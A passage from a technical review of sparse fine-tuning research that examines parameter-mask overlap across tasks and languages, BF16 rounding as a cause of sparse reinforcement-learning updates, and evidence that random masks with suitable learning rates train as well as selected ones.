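*Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-Tuning* (Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi, 2025) looks for the parameters that matter least to a task, whereas the studies discussed so far look for those that matter most. Its method, TaLoS, computes the same Fisher scores as FISH Mask but trains the parameters with the lowest scores. The aim is to add several separately trained difference vectors to one model without the tasks interfering with one another.

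The reasoning starts from a first-order approximation. If task t produces the difference vector τ_t, adding it changes the model's output f on an input x by about

τ_t · ∇_θ f(x, θ_pretrained)

This product should be zero for inputs from other tasks, so that τ_t leaves those tasks undisturbed. The developer may be unable to check this directly, for lack of data from those tasks. But if some parameters have gradients near zero on every task, restricting τ_t to them keeps the product small on every task. The same approximation applies to task t's own examples, so the method depends on these gradients being small but not exactly zero.

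Iurada and colleagues tested whether the same parameters have low sensitivity on all tasks. They used data from one task to find the 10 percent of parameters with the lowest sensitivity scores, set these to zero, and measured accuracy on that task and on others without any fine-tuning. The models kept their accuracy on all the tasks. They conclude that the least sensitive parameters can be identified from any one task.

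This tests function rather than overlap. Parameters that score as unimportant on one task's data are also dispensable for other tasks, but the sets chosen with data from two tasks could still differ. If a model has many dispensable parameters, two quite different sets, each a tenth of the model, could both pass the test. Finding out would require comparing the masks directly. A seed control would also be useful, because the scores come from a sample of examples and can also use randomly sampled labels. Iurada and colleagues refine the mask over several rounds to reduce the effect of noisy gradients.

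The result is compatible with the low overlaps found with grafting, because the two studies look at opposite ends of the range of parameter importance. Even if tasks depend on different parameters, many other parameters could have little effect on the pretrained model's performance on any task. A method that selects from those could produce similar masks for every task, so high overlap between tasks need not mean that the method has found shared skills.

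### Small overlaps between languages

For languages, the main evidence comes from an appendix to the paper that introduced LT-SFT. Ansell and colleagues trained difference vectors on text in each language, mostly from Wikipedia, and calculated the percentage of selected parameters that each pair of languages shared. They wanted to see whether training on similar languages changes similar parts of the network. The overlap was small for most pairs. The one exception they name is Mandarin Chinese and Cantonese, whose high overlap they attribute to their common ancestry.

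Each language mask contained about 7.6 million parameters, which is 4.3 percent of mBERT (a multilingual version of BERT) and 2.8 percent of XLM-R, the other model in the study. Two mBERT masks would therefore share about 4.3 percent of their parameters by chance, or more if all languages favour the same parts of the network.

Ansell and colleagues offer two explanations for the small overlaps. One is that most of the languages belong to different families or branches, so there is little reason to expect their masks to agree. The other is that a pretrained model contains many sets of parameters that would perform about equally well, and LT-SFT "selects randomly among these equally valid subsets". They conclude that a small overlap does not show that two languages rely on separate parts of the network.

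Repeating runs with different seeds would help distinguish these explanations. If unrelated languages need different parameters, two Wolof runs with different seeds should overlap much more than a Wolof run and a Maltese run. If LT-SFT picks at random among equally good sets, the two Wolof runs should overlap little as well. The appendix has no seed control, so its results cannot show whether one explanation is right or both are partly right.

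The languages in the study provide some evidence that relatedness is not the whole explanation. Kinyarwanda, Luganda and Swahili are all Bantu languages, and Arabic and Maltese are both Semitic, but Ansell and colleagues mention no high overlap for any pair within either group. These languages are less similar to each other than written Mandarin and Cantonese are, but if common ancestry strongly influenced the masks, some of the pairs would probably still stand out.

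The Mandarin–Cantonese exception counts against a purely random choice. If the two languages' masks overlap heavily, then by the earlier formula for selection probabilities, masks from repeated runs on at least one of them should overlap at least as heavily. This relies on a single pair of runs, but it suggests that, at least for these two languages, something in the model or the text leads LT-SFT to select many of the same parameters across runs.

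### Could shared characters explain the exception?

The overlap between Mandarin and Cantonese may come from their shared writing system. Both use Chinese characters, and mBERT gives each character its own vocabulary entry and its own row in the input embedding matrix. Training changes only the rows for entries that appear in the training text, so the two languages would update many of the same rows.

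An example with invented numbers shows how large this effect could be. The input embeddings make up about 92 million of mBERT's 178 million parameters. Suppose Mandarin and Cantonese use the same 5,000 rows of 768 numbers, or 3.84 million parameters. Each run selects 7.6 million parameters, 2 million at random from those rows and 5.6 million at random from the 86 million parameters outside the embeddings. The two masks would be expected to share about 1.04 million parameters in the embeddings (2 × 2 / 3.84) and 0.36 million elsewhere (5.6 × 5.6 / 86), or about 18 percent of each mask. For two languages with no rows in common, the overlap would be about 5 percent. Shared vocabulary alone could therefore make the overlap nearly four times as high, even if the selections in the rest of the network were unrelated.

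Japanese allows a rough check of this explanation. It is not related to Chinese but uses many of the same characters, so shared characters should raise its overlap with Mandarin. Ansell and colleagues do not name this pair as an exception, but this is weak evidence against the explanation because Japanese also uses two scripts of its own and often writes characters in different forms. Many of the other languages in the study use the Latin alphabet, but mBERT splits their text into words and parts of words, which differ more between languages than Chinese characters do.

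Calculating the overlap separately for the embeddings and for the other layers would test this directly. If Mandarin and Cantonese overlapped heavily only in the embeddings, the exception would reflect their shared characters. If they also overlapped heavily in the attention and feed-forward layers, the shared characters would not be enough to explain it, but similar grammar and similar Wikipedia topics could both contribute. Ansell and colleagues report only one percentage for each pair of languages.

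### Where the idea of equally good sets comes from

Ansell and colleagues cite Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky's *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) for the claim that many sets perform about equally well. That study fine-tuned BERT on GLUE tasks, pruned it, and retrained what was left. Some experiments removed individual weights, and others removed whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks. When whole components were removed, even networks made of the components rated least important could still be trained to perform well. Unlike the appendix on languages, the study included runs with different random seeds, and the components that survived pruning varied between them.

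Those results support the idea that different parts of BERT can serve the same task, but they are only indirect evidence about LT-SFT. An attention head in BERT-base contains nearly 200,000 weights, and a network made of heads rated unimportant still has millions of parameters to train. LT-SFT selects individual weights, keeps the others at their pretrained values, and in these experiments learns a language rather than a classification task. Its masks also outperformed random masks of the same size, so some sets of weights are better than others, although many different good sets could still exist.

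### Language subnetworks found by pruning

Other researchers have looked for the parts of a multilingual model that serve a particular language by removing parameters instead of updating them. Foroutan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language-neutral Sub-networks in Multilingual Language Models*, used lottery-ticket pruning to find subnetworks for eleven languages on three tasks. The subnetworks for different languages had similar structures, and a subnetwork found for one language was usually a good starting point for training on another. These results can seem to contradict those of Ansell and colleagues.

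The two results are compatible because a pruning mask typically keeps the largest weights, whereas an LT-SFT mask selects the weights that changed most during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning rarely changes a weight by much relative to its pretrained size, so the pruning masks for two languages can keep mostly the same weights even when the weights that change most differ between the languages.

Pruning masks are also denser than LT-SFT's language masks, because a pruned network usually has to keep a large share of its weights to work well. They therefore overlap far more by chance. A fair baseline for pruning masks would have to account for each weight's pretrained size as well as density.

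In *Examining Modularity in Multilingual LMs via Language-Specialized Subnetworks*, Choenni, Shutova and Garrette (2023) estimated how much a model's predictions in one language depended on training examples in that language and how much on examples in others. Subnetworks specialized for a language arose even in models trained without separate subnetworks. Training with a separate subnetwork for each language did not always increase the specialization, and sometimes led the model to rely more on examples from other languages. Using a different mask for each language therefore does not guarantee that what the model learns from each one stays separate.

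### Do denser updates interfere?

Overlap also matters when Ansell and colleagues add a language's difference vector to a task's. To see whether sparsity prevents interference between the two, they trained language and task vectors at densities from 5 to 100 percent and tested every combination. They ran these tests on parsing, which identifies the grammatical links between words, in five languages, and on finding names in five African languages.

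Performance fell markedly when the density rose above about 30 percent. Ansell and colleagues suspect that greater overlap caused the drop. If the masks were random, two vectors with a density of 5 percent would overlap on 0.25 percent of the model's parameters, and two with a density of 30 percent would overlap on 9 percent.

They also point out that overfitting could explain the decline. A denser vector can fit the training examples more closely and may pick up details that do not carry over to new text. Their training procedure gives this explanation some support, because they limited the first, unrestricted phase of task training to three passes through the data, compared with ten in the second, on the grounds that full fine-tuning overfits more easily. They add that performance usually starts to fall in the target language before it does in the source language. A dense English task vector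 could therefore do worse in Wolof even if it shared no parameters with the Wolof vector.

High nominal densities also overstate how many parameters change. Raising the density of the task vector above about 60 percent made no further difference. The additional parameters included embeddings that training leaves unchanged because their words never occurred in the task's training data.

Because overlap rises with density, varying density cannot separate the two explanations. The experiment also includes no overlap measurements or seed control. A better test would hold density at, say, 40 percent and vary only the overlap. A low-overlap version of the task vector could use only parameters outside the language mask, while a high-overlap version could use as many as possible from inside it. These restrictions could also make the task vector itself better or worse, so each version would need to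 be tested alone before being added to the language vector. If the high-overlap version lost more performance when combined, interference would be the likely cause. If both lost about the same amount, overlap would matter less than Ansell and colleagues suspected.

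## Why runs from one base model change some of the same parameters

Runs from the same pretrained model start with identical parameter values. Those values could make some parameters more likely to change than others, so runs could change some of the same parameters even when they learn different tasks. Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, because developers have published several models trained from one base model on different data.

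### Five models trained on different data

Zhu and colleagues compared five models that all started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. One run used mathematics problems, two used programming problems and two used a broader mixture. Four used the algorithm GRPO and the fifth used Reinforcement++. In block 13, the average Jaccard index between runs was 0.55 to 0.60, depending on the weight matrix, compared with the 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance.

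In the query matrix, which helps attention heads choose which words to use, the index was 0.580, compared with 0.430 expected by chance. These values correspond to one-sided overlaps of about 73.4 and 60.1 percent, so the overlap corrected for chance is (73.4 − 60.1)/(100 − 60.1) = 0.33. The other six matrices have corrected overlaps between 0.30 and 0.37. The two Tulu runs that differed only in seed had a corrected overlap of 0.38, so changing the data, and in some pairs the algorithm, seems to reduce agreement only slightly.

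That comparison is loose because the two studies used different base models, training methods and rules for counting a parameter as changed. The conversion also treats the five sets as equally large, although the runs changed between 46 and 64 percent of the model. Zhu and colleagues list the same data mixture for two of the models, ProRL and ProRL-v2, although they describe the five datasets as disjoint. The parameters changed in those two models may therefore overlap more than in the other nine pairs. There is also no comparison of runs from this base model that differ only in random seed.

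The pattern appears early in training. In a separate run, Zhu and colleagues found that the rows with the most changed weights after 240 steps still had the most after 1,200, although the total number of changed weights grew. *PRISM* (2026), which followed reinforcement learning in two other model families, also found that the set of changed weights grows gradually, and calls it "emergent, not predetermined". This is compatible with Zhu and colleagues' finding, because the set can grow while remaining densest in the same rows.

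### A limited step from the starting model

Zhu and colleagues explain the agreement in three steps. The first is that reinforcement learning keeps the model close to where it started. The model learns from answers it has just written, and each update makes the rewarded ones somewhat more likely, so its predictions shift only slightly. If K is the largest shift allowed, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the approximation behind FISH Mask gives

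½ δᵀFδ ≤ K

where δ is the update and F the Fisher information matrix. A parameter that changes alone can therefore move by at most √(2K/F_ii). One with a hundredth of the sensitivity can move ten times as far.

Other work supports this first step. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) found that a linear approximation around the base model closely reproduces models trained with reinforcement learning, but fails for models trained on example answers (supervised fine-tuning). In *What a Weight Update Buys*, Shiromani (2026) found that the difference vector was about 0.06 to 0.15 percent as long as the vector of starting parameters when reinforcement learning started directly from a pretrained model, and 15 to 16 percent as long for supervised fine-tuning.

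The second step concerns the direction of the updates. A weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple patterns, ordered by strength. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning left the strongest patterns almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning altered them much more. They also rebuilt each matrix from its strongest patterns alone and called the largest entries "principal weights". Reinforcement learning changed principal weights less often, and small weights more often, than expected by chance. They conclude that the structure of the pretrained model directs updates into directions of low curvature, where the predictions change least.

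Shiromani's measurements do not fit that conclusion well. Zhu and colleagues used principal weights as a stand-in for curvature, which took too much compute to measure, but Shiromani measured it directly for several published models. Updates from reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers had roughly 400 to 1,500 times the curvature of random updates of the same length, compared with about five times for supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning may still avoid the directions of highest curvature, but its updates are far from the flattest available.

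The third step, in which rounding removes small changes from the stored model, may be a simpler explanation for why reinforcement learning tends not to change principal weights. Zhu and colleagues report that the principal weights it did change mostly had small values, which supports this explanation.

### Rounding a large and a small weight

Bfloat16, or BF16, is a 16-bit number format with 128 evenly spaced values between each power of two and the next, so the gaps between values are wider for larger numbers. Training programs usually keep a more precise 32-bit copy of the parameters, add each update to that copy, and round the result to BF16 for the model's computations. A BF16 parameter changes only when its 32-bit copy has moved more than half a gap from the current BF16 value.

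*Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* reports that the median weight in the transformer blocks of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B has a size of 0.025. Between 1/64 and 1/32, the range that includes this weight, adjacent BF16 values are 0.000122 apart, so a weight must move about half that distance, 0.000061, before it rounds to a different value. With a typical learning rate of 0.000001, Adam moves a weight by about 0.000001 per update. The stored value therefore stays the same until about 61 updates have moved the weight in one direction.

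A weight of 0.0001 lies between 1/16,384 and 1/8,192, where half the gap between adjacent stored values is only 0.00000024, so a single update of 0.000001 changes its stored value. Both weights receive the same update, but only the smaller one would appear in the mask.

*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports the same effect in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. About 99 percent of the parameters had a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99 percent of the BF16 weights stayed the same. At the learning rate used, one update would typically change only weights smaller than about 0.0008 in magnitude, and 95 to 98 percent of the weights were larger.

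### A map of the base model's small weights

Every run from one base model starts with the same small weights, and these change easily whatever the training data. Some of the parameters that the runs change in common are therefore weights that were small in the base model.

A rough calculation suggests this part could be large. Suppose every weight drifts by a random amount of the same typical size, regardless of its position. The weight sizes reported for the 1.5-billion-parameter model roughly fit a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.037. If the drift is large enough to change 60 percent of the stored weights, a weight of 0.01 changes in about 83 percent of runs, one of 0.025 in 67 percent and one of 0.1 in 9 percent. Two independent runs would then share about 71 percent of their changed weights. The observed overlap for the query matrix is 73 percent, compared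 with 60 percent expected by chance.

Weight size and rounding could therefore produce most of the agreement even if the runs had nothing else in common. The estimate applies weight sizes from the whole model to a single matrix, and real drift probably varies from row to row. Comparing the masks within narrow bands of weight size would show how much agreement remains, but Zhu and colleagues do not report this comparison.

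They argue that rounding alone can't explain the pattern, because the 32-bit copy accumulates small changes until they are large enough to alter the stored weight. This is true of changes in the same direction, but changes in varying directions largely cancel. Their run on this model made about 1,280 updates with a learning rate of 0.000001. If each update had a random sign, the typical net drift would be √1,280 × 0.000001, or about 0.000036. Changing a weight of median size takes 0.000061, so most such weights would keep their stored values without any steering.

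### Rotating and permuting two layers

To test whether the base model causes the agreement, Zhu and colleagues altered two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing the model's outputs. Inside an attention head, the value matrix V produces a list of numbers and the output matrix O reads it. Multiplying both by the same rotation R has no effect on the result, because

(VR)(OR)ᵀ = VRRᵀOᵀ = VOᵀ

They rotated layer 25 in this way, and in layer 20 they reordered the attention heads consistently across all four attention matrices. They then trained the altered model and compared the weights that training changed with those changed in a run on the original model. Overlap fell to about chance in the two altered layers and stayed high in the others. A second run on the original model, used as a control, kept its high overlap in every layer.

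Given this result, the agreement must depend on the particular values in the base model, not only on a weight's place in the architecture. If training always favoured certain rows of a layer, for example, it would still have favoured them after the alteration.

However, the test does not show that training chose different connections. As with two networks trained from scratch, the same position now refers to different connections, so the masks could look unrelated even if training changed the same ones. Reversing the permutation before comparing the masks would fix this, but Zhu and colleagues do not report doing so.

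A rotation's effect on masks cannot be reversed this way, because each new weight is a mixture of many old ones. For example, rotating the pair (0.03, 0.0001) by 45 degrees gives weights with sizes of about 0.0213 and 0.0211. The smaller original weight would change easily and the larger one would not, but the new weights have almost the same rounding threshold. Under the small-weight explanation, overlap should therefore also collapse.

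Although Zhu and colleagues describe the rotation as disrupting the model's geometry, it preserves the strengths of the patterns in each matrix, and the curvature of the model's predictions once the directions are rotated too. It changes how that structure lines up with individual weights. Adam and rounding both act on weights one at a time, so either could give a different mask after the rotation.

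### Is the sparsity real?

Mukherjee and colleagues interpreted the unchanged parameters as evidence that reinforcement learning trains only a small subnetwork. Zhu and colleagues attribute the sparsity to rounding, which they say hides changes to many more parameters. To test this, they raised the learning rate, which should push more changes past the rounding threshold. They report that the sparsity largely disappeared, but give no figures. A higher learning rate also makes the underlying changes larger, so the test does not isolate the effect of rounding.

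The stochastic-rounding study provides a cleaner comparison. It trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model in BF16 and in FP16, with the same data and learning rate. For most weights, the values FP16 can represent are one eighth as far apart as those in BF16. After one iteration of four updates, 9.21 percent of the weights had changed in FP16 and 1.16 percent in BF16. The number format alone therefore made the changed set about eight times as large, at least at this early stage.

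The small changes that BF16 loses also seem to help the model learn. Models trained in FP16 reached a given reward in fewer iterations than those trained in BF16, and in simulated versions of BF16, each added bit of precision made learning faster. This suggests that the weights BF16 leaves unchanged still matter to training.

The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into updates, also affects how many parameters change. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with AdamW and with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). AdamW changed about 9 percent of the parameters and SGD less than 0.02 percent, but average test scores were nearly the same, at 55.6 with AdamW and 55.8 with SGD. The number of changed parameters therefore does not measure how many the task needs.

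Mukherjee's group has since proposed an explanation that does not require any gradients to be exactly zero. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, show that the expected gradient g_i of a parameter satisfies

|g_i| ≤ A · √F_ii

where A depends on the rewards or other training signal, and F_ii is the parameter's Fisher information. If A is moderate, parameters with little influence on the model's predictions must have small gradients. They tested this on Qwen3-1.7B-Base before any training. The 1 percent of parameters with the highest Fisher scores included 47.4 percent of those with the largest gradients, compared with 1 percent by chance.

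The learning signal is concentrated in some parameters, but the large share of weights that stay exactly the same depends heavily on rounding, the learning rate and the optimizer.

### What agreement across datasets says about the task

If a parameter has an 80 percent chance of changing when the model learns mathematics and the same chance when it learns programming, finding it in both masks is not evidence of anything specific to either task. When masks still agree after the training data changes, the agreement mainly reflects such general tendencies. Some of these tendencies come from the sizes of the base model's weights, and the Fisher result suggests that others come from how strongly each parameter affects the model's predictions. But the Fisher scores were calculated on mathematics prompts, so they may partly reflect that subject.

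The 0.33 for the five models and the 0.38 for the Tulu seeds come from different base models, so subtracting one from the other would not isolate the task's contribution. Learning also does not have to happen in the shared set, since Adewuyi and colleagues also trained successfully on random masks with almost no overlap.

### How far this carries over to supervised fine-tuning

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning moves parameters much further than reinforcement learning does, so rounding cancels fewer of the updates. Zhu and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning left 0.6 to 18.8 percent of the weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning left 36 to 92 percent unchanged. Guo and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00002 for some diff pruning tasks, which is 20 times the rate in the rounding example. At that rate, a weight of 0.025 would cross its rounding threshold after three or four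 updates in the same direction.

The training data also affects how many parameters change. When Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on correct answers similar to what the model would already write, 91.2 percent of the parameters stayed the same, even though the training was supervised. Two models trained with DPO on unfamiliar data kept only about 7 percent of their parameters unchanged. Supervised training on familiar answers may therefore behave more like reinforcement learning than ordinary supervised training.

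The Fisher bound applies to supervised training in principle, but it constrains little when the example answers are unlikely under the base model, because A becomes very large. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng tested their explanation only on reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation. The connection is more direct for FISH Mask, which selects parameters by their Fisher scores in the base model. Parameters that strongly affect the base model's predictions on many kinds of text will tend to appear in the masks for many tasks.

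LT-SFT and diff pruning rank parameters by how much they change, so they have no built-in preference for small weights when training keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights. Without that copy, BF16 rounds away any update that is too small relative to its weight. Shiromani found that this froze 90 to 91 percent of the parameters of Qwen2.5-0.5B at a learning rate of 0.000005, and 36 to 46 percent at 0.00005. LT-SFT could never select the frozen parameters, whatever the task or language. Every run would have to choose from the same small weights, which alone would make the masks overlap more.

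## Whether other parameter sets work equally well

Low overlap between runs could arise because many different sets of parameters work for a task, as Ansell and colleagues suggested for languages. Training on sets that the method did not select can confirm this explanation, but comparing masks can't. If several independent random masks all work as well as the selected one, most sets of that size probably would too.

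### FISH Mask against a random mask

Sung and colleagues' FISH Mask matched full fine-tuning on the GLUE test sets at a density of 0.5 percent, with an average of 82.6. A random mask of the same density averaged 76.8. About four fifths of the gap comes from three tasks with fewer than 9,000 training examples each: CoLA (61.6 against 43.2), RTE (71.2 against 61.3) and MRPC (87.1 against 77.8). On SST-2 the gap was 1.3 points, and on STS-B the random mask scored 87.7, ahead of the FISH Mask and full fine-tuning, both at 86.5.

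The learning rate may explain part of the large effect that selection seems to have in these results. Sung and colleagues tried rates of 10⁻⁵, 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, and allowed rates up to 10⁻³ only for BitFit, which trains just the model's biases. The biases make up 0.08 percent of BERT-large, yet BitFit averaged 81.2, almost the same as a FISH Mask of that density (81.3) and well above a random mask with six times as many parameters.

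A rough calculation shows why a random mask needs a larger learning rate. Adam moves each trainable parameter by about the learning rate η at every step, in the direction that lowers the loss. If g_i is the gradient for parameter i, one step lowers the loss by approximately

η · Σ |g_i|, summed over the parameters in the mask

For a random mask of density p, this sum is about p times the sum for the whole model. Matching the progress per step of full fine-tuning therefore requires a learning rate 1/p times as high, or 200 times as high at a density of 0.5 percent. Sung and colleagues found a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ effective for most tasks. Multiplying that by 200 gives 10⁻², which is a hundred times the highest rate they tried for the random mask.

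A FISH Mask needs a smaller increase because it selects parameters with large gradients. If their gradients were 20 times the average, a FISH Mask at 0.5 percent density would make as much progress per step as a random mask at 10 percent. Some of its advantage at a fixed learning rate could therefore come from faster training rather than from parameters that only it can find. The shortfall on small datasets fits this explanation because seven passes through a small dataset allow few steps. However, STS-B is also small and does not fit.

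### Random masks with larger learning rates

Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, searched a much wider range of learning rates. They fine-tuned three OPT language models on 11 datasets, mostly from SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, with 1,000 training examples for each. At a density of 0.1 percent, random masks averaged 70.9 on the 1.3-billion-parameter model and 75.8 on the 13-billion-parameter model, compared with 70.2 and 75.8 for full fine-tuning.

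The best learning rate rose as the masks became sparser, reaching 10⁻¹ at a density of 0.001 percent, a rate that made other fine-tuning methods diverge. Xu and Zhang also fine-tuned an image model, and on three of the five datasets the best rates followed the 1/p rule exactly: 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning, 10⁻³ at 1 percent, 10⁻² at 0.1 percent and 10⁻¹ at 0.01 percent.

They measured the curvature of the loss, which limits how large a step gradient descent can safely take, to explain why such large steps don't cause divergence. Freezing parameters removes directions in which the loss could curve sharply, so it can't raise the highest curvature. In their measurements, the highest curvature fell as the masks became sparser. The solutions also lay further from the pretrained values, as expected if fewer parameters have to produce the same change in the model's answers.

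This does not directly overturn the GLUE result, because Xu and Zhang used different models and much smaller training sets and did not test FISH Mask. They also restricted their masks to the query and value matrices of the attention layers, which contain about 15 percent of the parameters in the 1.3-billion-parameter model. The masks are therefore random only within a part of the network that researchers already knew to be suitable for fine-tuning. Settling the question would require training FISH Masks and random masks on the same tasks and searching the same wide range of learning rates for both.

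### Random selection across languages

Ansell and colleagues compared random masks with LT-SFT on two tasks in 16 languages, adding a language's difference vector to a task's in both cases. In part-of-speech tagging, LT-SFT averaged 71.1 percent and the random masks 69.2. In parsing, LT-SFT found the correct grammatical link and its label for 37.8 percent of words, and the random masks for 33.9 percent. The random masks still roughly matched MAD-X, then the leading method, which scored 68.6 in tagging and 34.1 in parsing. MAD-X adds small trainable modules to the network.

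The advantage of selection depended on the language. In tagging, random masks did slightly better than LT-SFT in each of the three high-resource languages, Arabic, Japanese and Chinese, averaging 63.9 against 63.4. mBERT had seen all three in pretraining. In the other 13 languages, which were new to the model, LT-SFT averaged 72.9 and random masks 70.4. In labelled parsing, LT-SFT led by 1.4 points in the high-resource languages and 4.5 in the rest. Selection therefore seems to help more when the model has more to learn, though not always. In Uyghur, one of the new languages, random masks tagged 64.7 percent of words correctly and LT-SFT only 59.1 percent.

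The learning rate is a smaller concern here because the masks were denser, covering 4.3 percent of the parameters for each language and 8 percent for the best task vectors. But Ansell and colleagues used an initial rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ throughout, including for the full fine-tuning in LT-SFT's first phase. Under the 1/p rule, random masks of these densities would need rates about 12 to 23 times as high.

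### The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis

Adewuyi and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether many sets work, using reinforcement learning. They trained three Qwen2.5 models, two with 0.5 billion parameters and one with 1.5 billion. The tasks were school and competition mathematics, and Alphabet Sort, in which the model sorts a growing list of names over two turns. The reward came from an automatic check of the model's answers. Each mask randomly selected the same share of parameters from every weight matrix and stayed fixed for the whole run of 100 or 150 steps.

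At a density of 1 percent, they trained with 20 different masks, and nearly all matched or exceeded full training. The smaller models have about 490 million parameters, so each mask contains about 4.9 million. Two masks share 490 million × 0.01 × 0.01 = 49,000 parameters on average, or 1 percent of each mask. For five masks, the expected number of parameters common to all of them is 490 million × 0.01⁵, or about 0.05. So if training succeeds with all five random masks, probably no single parameter has to be trainable for the model to learn the task.

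The sets still have to be large enough. With five masks at each density, performance stayed close to that of full training at densities down to 0.05 percent, then fell sharply at 0.01 percent and below. The learning rates followed the 1/p rule down to about the same density.

| Density | Rate under the 1/p rule | Rate used for 0.5 billion parameters | Rate used for 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
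| 100% | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1% | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.1% | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| 0.01% | 10⁻² | 10⁻³ | 4 × 10⁻³ |
| 0.001% | 10⁻¹ | 5 × 10⁻³ | 10⁻² |

The position of the trainable parameters also made some difference. On every combination of task and model, a random mask did better than training only the first or last layer. A random mask reaches every layer, so its success does not mean any set of the same size would work.

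Adewuyi and colleagues explain the results with the Fisher information matrix. Reinforcement learning changes the model's predictions only slightly at each step. If the predictions are sensitive to only r directions in parameter space, an update's effect depends only on how far it moves along each of them. To produce a given effect, a mask with k trainable parameters must then satisfy r equations in k unknowns. This is usually possible when k is well above r, as long as each direction is spread over many parameters. They estimate r at about 44 for one of the smaller models, so a mask with millions of parameters would have far more than it needs.

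The evidence for this explanation is limited. The estimate of r comes from gradients saved at 150 training steps, which can't reveal more than 150 directions, however many exist. Adewuyi and colleagues also assume that the directions are spread widely across parameters, without testing this. If they were spread so widely that no parameter had a large role in any direction, no Fisher score could be far above the average, and the scores would give FISH Mask little basis for selecting parameters. The collapse also occurs at about 49,000 parameters, a thousand times the estimated r. One possible reason is that, at a density of 0.01 percent, each parameter must move about 10,000 times as far as in full training, and the approximation holds only for small steps. Random masks also worked in Xu and Zhang's supervised fine-tuning, so the small steps of reinforcement learning can't be the only reason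 many sets succeed.

The experiments also have limits. The largest model had 1.5 billion parameters and the runs were short. Training collapsed more often with random masks than with full training. All runs used the same training seed, which isolates the effect of the mask but doesn't measure the normal variation between seeds. Adewuyi and colleagues did not test how much the models forgot, but they suspect that random masks cause more forgetting than full training.

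### Retraining only the changed parameters

Mukherjee and colleagues trained all of a model's parameters with reinforcement learning and recorded which ones changed. They then returned to the starting model and trained only those parameters, using the same data, settings and number of steps. With DPO, the retrained model averaged 41.9 on five tests of reasoning and knowledge, compared with 40.3 for the model with all parameters trained. With PRIME, the retrained model scored 72.2 percent on mathematics problems, compared with 69.8 percent.

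The two models also had nearly the same parameter values. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁵, 94.0 percent of the parameters matched for DPO and 90.5 percent for PRIME, and all of them matched with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴.

Much of this agreement is automatic, because the frozen parameters keep their starting values in the second run and the first run had barely changed them. DPO training left about 81 percent of the published Tulu model's parameters unchanged. If the first run here left the same share unchanged, only 13 of the 94 percentage points come from parameters that were free to move, and about a third of the free parameters ended at different values. The looser tolerance is also a weak test. At the peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a parameter would need about 200 steps in the same direction to move by 10⁻⁴, so many may never have moved that far in either run.

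The accuracy results show that the changed set is enough for the task, but other sets might also work, because Mukherjee and colleagues tested only that one. Their mask came from a finished run on the same data. Freezing parameters that hardly moved in that run removes little from each update, so the second run can follow nearly the same path as the first. A random mask blocks that path, so the model has to reach a good solution by changing other parameters. Adewuyi and colleagues' results suggest that it often can, at least in smaller models and with a higher learning rate.

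### Masks built from the base model

Zhu and colleagues built masks from the pretrained values alone and used them for reinforcement learning on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. One mask contained the principal weights, which are the half most prominent in each matrix's strongest patterns. Another contained the other half. A third contained weights with small values, and a fourth combined the small and non-principal weights. For comparison, they trained a random mask with the same density in each layer as the fourth. They averaged scores over four mathematics tests.

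| Trainable weights | Share of weights | Score after 320 steps | Score after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| Non-principal | 50% | 55.4 | 56.9 |
| Small | 59% | 56.7 | 57.8 |
| Small or non-principal | 74% | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Random | 74% | 55.3 | 56.9 |

The small-weight mask did better than the random mask after both 320 and 500 steps, although it selected fewer weights. The combined mask also beat the random one, by 0.9 points after 320 steps and 1.5 after 500. But nearly all of the 1.5-point lead comes from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. On the other three tests, the combined and random masks were within 0.4 points of each other.

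The principal and non-principal masks select complementary sets of weights, and each set was trained alone. The principal half did worse, but every mask used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, at which BF16 rounding hides many changes to large weights. With the principal mask, the model's predictions also moved away from the base model's more slowly. The principal half may therefore be less suitable for the task, or it may only need larger steps. Training each half at its own best learning rate would help distinguish these explanations.

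### A FISH Mask split between two workers

Sung and colleagues also split a FISH Mask into two parts with roughly equal total Fisher information. They were testing distributed training, in which two computers each fine-tune a copy of BERT-large and periodically send their changes to a server that adds them together. They report that training a different part of the mask on each computer worked worse than training the whole mask on both, but they give no scores for the split.

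This result does not establish that the parts need each other, because the experiment tested the sum of two updates rather than each part alone. Between exchanges, each worker trained its own part of the mask while its copy of the other worker's parameters stayed outdated. Two updates that each improve the model separately can work badly when added, for example if both correct the same error. Fine-tuning two models, one on each part, would show whether each part is sufficient on its own.

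### When the choice of parameters matters

Which parameters are chosen matters less when a mask contains enough of them, and their number may be a better guide to what is enough than the density. Xu and Zhang's three models differ in size by factors of about ten, so the same number of trainable parameters gives a different density in each. The table shows how far the average score with random masks was above or below the average with full fine-tuning.

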